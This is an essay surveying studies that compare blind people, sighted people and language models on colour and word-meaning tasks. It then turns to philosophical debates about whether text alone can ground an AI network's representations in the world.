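In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do (described in Barratt 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). They asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults to name a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did.

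The groups were much more alike when they judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both thought that two strawberries probably would, as would two stop signs, whose colour has a purpose. They thought that two books, which can be any colour, probably wouldn't. When the researchers asked whether two people would do the same thing with an object, both groups thought this more likely for manufactured objects, such as cars, than for natural ones, such as leaves, so they were not simply assuming that natural things are more uniform in every way.

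Participants then imagined discovering an island full of unfamiliar objects, including a green gem that the islanders used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals at home. They guessed whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour. Nobody could have memorised the answers, but blind and sighted participants again responded in much the same way. The two groups differed clearly only on real objects, where blind participants distinguished somewhat less sharply between natural things and manufactured things whose colour has no purpose.

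The groups also gave similar explanations. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group said the colour was a convention, and about a quarter said it made the object easier to see.

The blind participants were missing many of the facts but understood the general pattern, which is almost the reverse of Locke's prediction that blind people would know isolated facts without understanding them. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. A follower of Locke could still object that knowing why stop signs are red is knowledge about signs and drivers rather than about red.

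### Three-way estimates of colourfulness

In 2025 Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a language model to estimate how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The model was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 that the researchers describe as trained only on text. They chose 30 pairs of objects with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours helps one object to do its job but not the other. The pairs included a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and fruit sweets and mild painkillers.

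Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher estimates for objects that benefit from being colourful, and by a similar margin. Hauptman and colleagues also asked a separate group of sighted people how helpful many colours would be for each object. These ratings correlated with the blind group's estimates at 0.82 and with the sighted group's at 0.84. This fits the idea that blind people work out how colourful something is by considering what its makers wanted.

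The researchers set aside 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group and compared everyone else with that group's average. The correlation was 0.72 for a typical sighted person and 0.59 for a typical blind person. The correlation with GPT-4's estimates was about 0.50 for both groups. Hauptman and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 does not fully capture human performance.

These figures make GPT-4 look less like a person than it was. Averaging the answers of 40 people removes many individual quirks, which raises the correlation with that average, whereas GPT-4 apparently gave only one set of answers. It is fairer to ask how well one person agrees with another. For the 19 sighted people outside the reference group, the paper gives an agreement score, Kendall's $W$, of 0.57, where 1 would mean that everyone ranked the objects identically. If all $k$ people judged every object, the average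 correlation between two of them is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{kW - 1}{k - 1} = \frac{19 \times 0.57 - 1}{18} \approx 0.55.$$

By this measure, GPT-4's estimates matched a person's nearly as well as two sighted people's estimates matched each other. But it made some strange errors. Its estimate of scrapbooking tape's colourfulness was 4.75 standard deviations above its own average, while sighted people thought the tape was less colourful than the average object.

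The researchers also compared groups by the difference within each pair. For example, if a group gave nine colours to the fairy tale book and two to the manual, the difference would be seven. The objects in a pair have similar shapes, so this comparison tests more precisely whether two groups agree about how much an object's purpose affects its colours.

| Comparison | All 60 objects, individual people | Differences within 30 pairs, group averages |
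|---|---|---|
| Sighted with sighted | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4's differences followed those of blind people but had no statistically reliable relationship with those of sighted people. The most likely reason is that sighted people's estimates draw on memories of particular books and sweets, with details that blind people and GPT-4 could not infer from knowing what the colours are for. When asked about the fairy tale book, one sighted participant replied, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours "grab a kid's attention", and GPT-4 gave a similar reason.

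The correlations fit this explanation. If GPT-4 and sighted people had in common only what each shared with blind people, the expected correlation between them would be roughly $0.60 \times 0.51$, or 0.31, not far from 0.23. But with only 30 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.55. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways, since only the blind people's differences matched those of sighted people. That may be true, but the gap between 0.51 and 0.23 is weak evidence for it.

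People's explanations may not reveal how they reached their answers, but a sighted person who mentions a book at home has seen that book. GPT-4's explanations are even weaker evidence of how it reached its estimates. It justified one answer with "Most I've seen", although it has never seen an instruction manual. It was presumably imitating the sighted people who wrote most of its training text.

### Ratings of thousands of words

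*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the words on 18 scales, following the same instructions that people had received in two earlier studies. Seven scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six measured how much people experience something through each sense, including awareness of the inside of the body. The other five measured how much people experience something through actions of a part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

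Agreement was usually strong on the general scales, with correlations above 0.5 for most of them, and weaker on the scales for the senses and actions. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those comparisons on the senses and actions.

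They then combined the scales of each type to see which words came out as similar. Pasta should be closer to noodles than to roses, for example, even though both pasta and roses have a strong smell. Here too, the OpenAI models did best on the general scales and by far the worst on actions. Google's models were about equally poor on the senses and on actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may do poorly on actions because people write less about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

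Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The newer models improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, and the companies published few details of their training, so images may not have caused all of this improvement.

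In the three-way study, Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4 was trained on images. Users could give that version only text, but it may still have been trained on images. If it was, its estimates of colourfulness don't show what a network can learn from text alone.

### Describing abstract ideas without a scale

Rating scales specify which features a model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether models mention the same kinds of features as people when none are suggested. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to give properties, situations or associations that abstract words bring to mind. Another model then sorted the answers into categories. Among the answers for "art", for example, a colourful painting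 is a sensory association, awe is an emotion and creativity is another abstract idea.

In an experiment with 293 nouns, the models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer emotions and internal states. The researchers measured whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model had an average correlation with people of about 0.38, and the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 different words, the correlations were similar, at 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

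The same models did much better on a rating task that used 751 nouns and 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people, and larger models generally did better. On the 93 words shared with the 293-noun experiment, models reached 78.4 per cent of the human figure when they rated the words but only 31.8 per cent when they described them freely. They could rate how strongly a word was connected with emotion, but their free descriptions didn't mention emotion for the same words as people's did.

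The human figures of 0.97 and 0.92 are for averages over many people, so they don't show how well one person's short list would match everyone else's. The researchers ran each model ten times, but ten lists from one model are more like ten lists from one person than lists from ten people. Also, the people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations. Neither problem is likely to explain why the models differed from people in similar ways. Some of the difference may come from the training that follows next-token prediction, because models without it were moderately closer to people.

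GPT-3.5, PaLM, the first Gemini and the GPT-4 version that Hauptman and colleagues used are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The newer models were much closer to people when they rated words than when they described them freely, but the two Gemma 3 models that Chlapanis and colleagues examined in more detail still gave poor sensory ratings. Even newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

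### Other differences between blind people and language models

Unlike a text-only network, a blind person can pick up a cup and hear it break. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects too large or distant to handle, but equally often for objects they could handle. Touch may therefore explain some of what blind people know about shape and texture.

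Nobody can learn by touch that a banana is yellow, but other experience can still help a blind person reason about colour. Someone who has tried to keep a child interested in a story knows why a publisher might want bright pictures, whereas GPT-4 has only descriptions of bored children to draw on. Blind people can also ask questions when they don't understand something, and like anyone else they learned about causes as children partly by trying things out. A large language model, however, can store many more isolated facts. GPT-4 gives the same colours as sighted people for aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink). A blind person and a model may therefore reach the same answer about colour in different ways.

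The samples of blind people are small and probably unrepresentative. For the studies of animals and colourfulness, the researchers recruited blind participants at national conventions of the National Federation of the Blind. Those in the animal study averaged 15.5 years of education. People who attend these conventions may know more about the sighted world than other blind people, or have more practice talking about it.

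Behaviour is an imperfect guide to internal representations in people, as it was in the studies of taxi networks. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) reports that blind and sighted people gave different answers about which birds and mammals are alike. Yet blind people's brains showed a clear specialisation for living things in regions that handle meaning.

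A language model's ratings may likewise leave out information that its activations contain. Chlapanis and colleagues searched two Gemma 3 models for internal features whose values track people's ratings of words. For some scales, the best feature matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. When the researchers held one such feature at a high value in the smaller model, the share of social properties in its descriptions rose by 14.7 percentage points. But they chose the best match from many features, and some of the features also responded to unrelated words. The models therefore contain some of the information missing from their answers, but the results are not good evidence that they represent smells and movements as people do.

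## Philosophical arguments over whether text can connect a network to the world

The taxi network trained on random walks contains an accurate map of Manhattan, and researchers changed its turns by editing its position on that map. If another city happened to have exactly the same streets, the map would fit it equally well, but hardly anyone would say it was a map of that city, because the city played no part in the training. The question of what an internal structure represents, which philosophers discuss as aboutness or intentionality, is therefore separate from how accurately the structure fits something.

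Someone who thinks that Sydney is on the west coast of Australia has a false belief about Sydney. If a belief were about whatever it fit best, this one might be a true belief about Perth. A belief or a map therefore has to be about something before it can be wrong about it. Researchers can use probes and interventions to show that a network's activations match a city and that the network uses them, but these methods don't settle whether a network trained only on text can represent a city at all.

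### The symbol grounding problem and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more definitions. A computer that manipulates symbols by rules has the same difficulty. Its programmer may know that a symbol stands for horses, but nothing in the program connects the symbol to horses. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting some symbols to the senses, so that the system could recognise the things they stand for, and defining the rest from those. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

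Harnad (2025) estimates in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that as few as 1,000 words may need this direct connection, based on analyses of how dictionary definitions depend on one another. People learn to recognise the categories these words name by trial and error, and can then learn the other words from teachers, textbooks or even language models. Harnad therefore accepts that people can know things by testimony. They can learn what uranium is without handling it, and people born blind can learn about yellow through other words they know. A model trained only on text has none of the directly learned categories, so in Harnad's view it can connect words only to other words.

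Bender and Koller made a similar case against language models with a story, which Iwan Williams (2025) retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Its answers seem sensible, and some of them mention coconuts, although it has no way of connecting that signal to coconuts. The argument can be set out in four premises:

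1. The octopus receives only signals and learns only the patterns among them.
2. To know what a signal means, one must connect it to something outside the signals, such as coconuts or what A wants to say about them.
3. The patterns alone are not enough to make that connection.
4. A language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.

If all four claims are true, a language model can't learn what words mean. Critics mostly accept that the octopus receives only signals, but they dispute what meaning requires or argue that signals from people who have seen coconuts already connect it to the world.

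In Bender and Koller's original version, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. This part of the story is less convincing now that chatbots answer such questions sensibly. But they learned from a vast amount of writing that includes advice about bears, while the octopus heard only two people chatting. A's question tests how much the octopus has learned, and even an octopus that gave perfect advice might not know what a bear is.

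A person who knew coconuts only from letters would be much better placed to understand them than the octopus, having eaten other fruit and seen other trees. The argument therefore doesn't imply that people who rely on testimony lack knowledge. It has to depend on the model having no first-hand experience at all, because the letter reader's knowledge of coconuts is also second-hand.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

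Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts. Someone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried and that a bachelor who marries becomes a husband. The paper rejects the assumption that meaning is mainly a link between words and things. "Justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to it, and so does "unicorn" although unicorns don't exist.

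For a language model to have meanings in this sense, its internal states must relate to one another roughly as human concepts do. Researchers have to examine the states to check this, and can't rule it out merely because the model was trained on text. A 2021 study that Williams describes provides some evidence for it. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" to three early language models and compared the activations with a standard coordinate system for colours as people perceive them. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest.

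A pattern of relations doesn't determine which things are related. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit a given structure. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) accept that relations may be all there is to the meaning of logical words such as "and". For a word like "dog", they argue, relations to other representations lead only to more representations and don't connect the word to dogs.

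Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, since they already separate meaning from reference in their title. They give a good reason to think that the octopus could learn part of what "coconut" means, but no good reason to think that its signals are about coconuts. On their view, people who depend on testimony can still have much of a concept. For example, a blind person who can explain why stop signs are red has a good part of the concept of red.

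### Correspondences that a system uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea and others have tried to get from structure to aboutness by adding a condition. In symbols, a structural correspondence pairs each internal state $a$ with a thing $f(a)$ such that

$$R(a,b) \iff S(f(a), f(b)).$$

In a rat's brain, for example, neurons called place cells are each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. $R$ could be a strong connection between two place cells, and $S$ could be the closeness of their two spots. Such correspondences are far too common to be enough on their own to make something a representation. Williams imagines that distances among the activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, which would not make the frog's brain represent the asteroids.

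The system must also exploit the correspondence, which Williams, following Shea, divides into two conditions. The system's processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match relations in the world. Place cells may meet both conditions. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through the connections among the cells while the rat stays still, and the rat finds a short path only if those connections match the layout of its surroundings.

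Language models can probably meet the first part. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector to its activations that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". But the method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often made the right city more likely without making it the answer.

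The second part is harder to establish because a model's success could be due to either the real relation between countries and capitals or the pattern in which people write their names. Williams asks what would happen if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the news spread slowly. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would name the wrong capital but correctly predict what most people were still writing.

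Williams proposes an experiment to separate the structure of the world from the structure of text. People often write "Australia" near "Sydney" and "Nigeria" near "Lagos", though neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or these writing habits, and see which change improved its performance more. If fitting the true capitals helped more, the model would be using a correspondence with the world. Even a model trained only to predict text might do this, if representing the true capitals helped it predict what different people write about them.

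In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then shifted the activations for city names. Shifting them away from the city's true position made the models much worse at naming its country, while shifting them towards it helped slightly. But the researchers did not compare these shifts with shifts towards patterns in text. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict words.

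Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a photograph of a cat preserves the cat's structure but does not refer to the cat. Cojocariu considers a language model worse off because it resembles a map copied from other maps by someone who never visited the place. Neither comparison is a strong objection. A photograph doesn't use its structure, so Shea and Williams wouldn't count it as a representation in their sense. Nearly every map people own is copied from other maps, and a tourist's map of Lima is still a map of Lima even if the person who drew it never went there.

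A more serious problem for the account is deciding whether a language model's answers are about the world or about patterns in text. This problem doesn't arise in the same way for people. If Poland moved its capital, someone who had only read that Warsaw is the capital and hadn't heard about the move would be wrong about Poland, because they meant to say which city is the capital, not what people usually write. If learning something second-hand made the belief one about text, nobody alive would have beliefs about ancient Rome. But when a language model answers "Warsaw", there is no obvious reason to count it as a mistake, at least if the model was trained only to predict text.

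### What training selects for

Teleosemantics, a philosophical answer to the same problem in animals, holds that the history of natural selection determines what counts as a mistake. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which may be flies or pellets thrown by an experimenter. The frog's detector responds to both, but it exists because earlier frogs that responded to flies got fed. Its function is therefore to indicate flies, or perhaps food, so when it responds to a pellet, it misrepresents the pellet.

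For a language model's internal state to be about something in the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière require it to carry information about that thing and to have been selected because it carries that information. Text meets the first condition indirectly, since people who deal with the world wrote it. They point out that people also know about some things, such as quarks and ancient cities, only through books, instruments and other people. They add that a language model depends on such indirect links for everything, which they call a substantial difference.

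Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case for the second condition is the fine-tuning of chatbots after they have learned to predict text. In a simple version, people read pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and training makes the chosen answers more probable. Training preserves internal states that carry information about the world because they help produce accurate answers. A chatbot that names the wrong capital therefore fails by the standard used to train it. More tentatively, they argue that next-token prediction can have the same effect in strictly limited domains. For example, training preserved Othello-GPT's representation of the board because that representation helped predict legal moves.

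They accept an odd consequence of this account. Suppose a network's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a finished chatbot. It would give the same answers, but its states would be about nothing because they had no history of selection. Nobody could detect the difference by examining the activations or talking to the network. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of whether models might be just as successful without any referential grounding. In this case they clearly would be, so on this account, having states that are about something does not make a network more capable.

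Cojocariu's main objection is that a language model gets its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers. A frog goes hungry if it snaps at pellets, whereas a chatbot isn't penalized for a false statement that the rater believes. The raters experience the world themselves, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes more specifically that the states of a model trained only on prediction represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. If every rater thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, fine-tuning would reward the model for saying so.

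The same is true of a pupil whose geography teacher has never been to Peru. The teacher marks answers against her own beliefs, and will mark a true answer wrong if those beliefs are false. Yet the pupil still learns about Peru, not about the teacher's beliefs. Cojocariu could reply that the pupil already knew mountains and towns from experience, and that seems right. But then the objection depends on the missing experience, as it did in the story of the octopus, rather than on the borrowed standard.

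The objection also applies less well to some newer kinds of training. When a program checks whether a model's code runs, the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training selects some internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. They think attaching a camera or a robot body to a finished language model would not be enough, because the model's own states would still have the same history.

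Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to mean a place where they would die without a suit, and the meaning of "heavy" shifts because gravity is 0.38 times Earth's. The model may keep recommending going outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. The example shows a real difference, because experience corrects the settlers while the model's weights stay the same. But the model can be out of date and still be about the world, just as an old map can get a rebuilt city's streets wrong only because it is a map of that city.

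These objections rest on a theory of how words come to refer to things. Cojocariu holds that a child first gets to know dogs by meeting them, then attaches the word "dog" to that experience, and only later learns to use the word in general statements such as "dogs are mammals". Reference connects the later use to the earlier one, so a system that starts with general statements can never achieve it. Read strictly, this would mean that hardly anyone can refer to uranium, because few people have encountered it. Cojocariu presumably doesn't want that result, and could avoid it by letting words for things we haven't experienced get their reference from words for things we have. That is Harnad's view again, and anyone who holds it while denying that text alone is enough must explain why text can convey what "uranium" refers to but can never convey what the first few words refer to.

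### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that he still meant elms when he said "elm" because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference. If a word's reference depended only on what was in the speaker's head, his "elm" and his "beech" would have referred to the same trees. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names, which speakers pass to one another in a chain that leads back to the person or place named.

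Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, extend this argument to language models. Even if a model's input is only text, that text has a history that connects it to the world. People wrote "elm" because of elms, and a model that continues the practice may be using their word. If so, the octopus's signals do refer to coconuts, because it picked them up from two people who had coconuts around them. The octopus might refer to coconuts while knowing almost nothing about them, just as Putnam referred to elms while knowing little about them.

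On this account, a model's words can refer to things whatever its internal structure, as long as the model stands in the right relation to the people whose words it uses. It's hard to say what that relation is. Reproducing people's words isn't enough, since a photocopy of a letter about elms contains words that refer to elms, but the photocopier itself doesn't refer to anything. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, since otherwise somebody who called a pet "Napoleon" would be talking about the emperor. Whether language models have such intentions is at least as controversial as whether their words refer.

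Putnam thought a machine needed more than a place in a chain of words to refer to things. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined a machine that could converse about apples and fields but had no sense organs, and he denied that its words referred to them. A person who can't pick out elms has still seen trees and could ask someone to point to an elm, whereas Putnam's machine could not recognise an apple put in front of it.

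The theory can account for testimony, since it was designed to explain how people talk about things they know only from others. It is less useful for judging world models. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the word "Manhattan" in a chatbot's answer refers to Manhattan even if the chatbot has no map of it. And the taxi network never received any street names, so something other than an inherited word must make its map a map of Manhattan.

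### Libraries and discoverers

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that language models should be compared with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that comparing them with people is a mistake. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing those facts. Similarly, a language model condenses a mass of text and lets people rearrange it. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through what they wrote.

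Farrell and colleagues argue that language models, like libraries, don't find things out. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, build new models of it and revise them. Language models, in their view, only sample text, and invent facts because they "have no conception of truth and falsity". Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system could one day look for the truth as people do, but they don't expect more data and computing power to get language models there. Farrell explains why in a later essay, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), arguing that a model's contact with the physical world doesn't feed back into what it has learned, so it can't learn by experiment, which is where most useful new knowledge comes from.

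The view that language models are a cultural technology differs from the octopus argument. The books in a library are about the world, so a language model could be a cultural technology and still represent Manhattan. The view also allows that people can gain knowledge from testimony. Farrell and colleagues regard learning from others as perhaps the secret of human success, and claim only that passing knowledge on is different from discovering it.

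Yet people sometimes make discoveries by reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, with unusually thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other, and nobody had suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil. Swanson suggested it from his reading alone, but finding out whether he was right required testing it on patients. A small trial later found that fish oil helped some of them.

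The mathematical results of 2026 are a stronger reply. A model that disproves a conjecture with a counterexample nobody had written down has discovered something, which no library catalogue has done. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025, before these results, that language models transmit rather than discover, and that general statement is no longer true of mathematics. The narrower claim about learning from experiment holds up better, because checking a chemical reaction, unlike checking a proof, requires a physical test. Even there, a model that runs programs or directs laboratory tests gets results that nobody has written down, although its weights usually don't change in response.

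Language models estimate the probabilities of sequences of words, as Farrell and colleagues write, but this does not rule out a world model. Othello-GPT estimates the probabilities of sequences of moves, and it does so by computing the state of the board. *AI as social technology* (2026), by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, makes the more useful prediction that a statistical model trained to do well on average will do worst in situations that were rare or absent in its training data, and may give no sign of it. The taxi network's errors fit this prediction, since they cluster in combinations of circumstances that were rare in its training routes.

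Others accept the comparison but think it makes language models more interesting. Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025), observes that writing began as a passive echo of speech but later made the index, the novel and the scientific paper possible. The critic Leif Weatherby, whose book *Language Machines* Farrell discusses, goes further and denies that the value of culture depends on its connection to the material world. He thinks we can learn something about language from a system that produces it without referring to anything, since much of human language works that way too.

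### Representation without understanding or consciousness

Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a blog post that a system's states can represent the world even if the system has no mind, doesn't understand language and isn't conscious. For example, neurons in the visual part of the brain represent edges, though no single neuron understands what an edge is. A reader objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature but doesn't understand it, and that adding more causes and effects would change nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière had not claimed that adding them would produce understanding.

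Those states may not represent what people expect, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because a language model's training is so unlike human life, it could produce contents that match no human concept, even though people wrote the text. A probe trained to find latitude would then detect whatever the network represents that is closest to it.

Having a mind in the ordinary sense, with beliefs and desires, takes more than representing the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Consciousness is a further question, because none of the accounts of representation described here requires it, and a network could satisfy them all without feeling anything.
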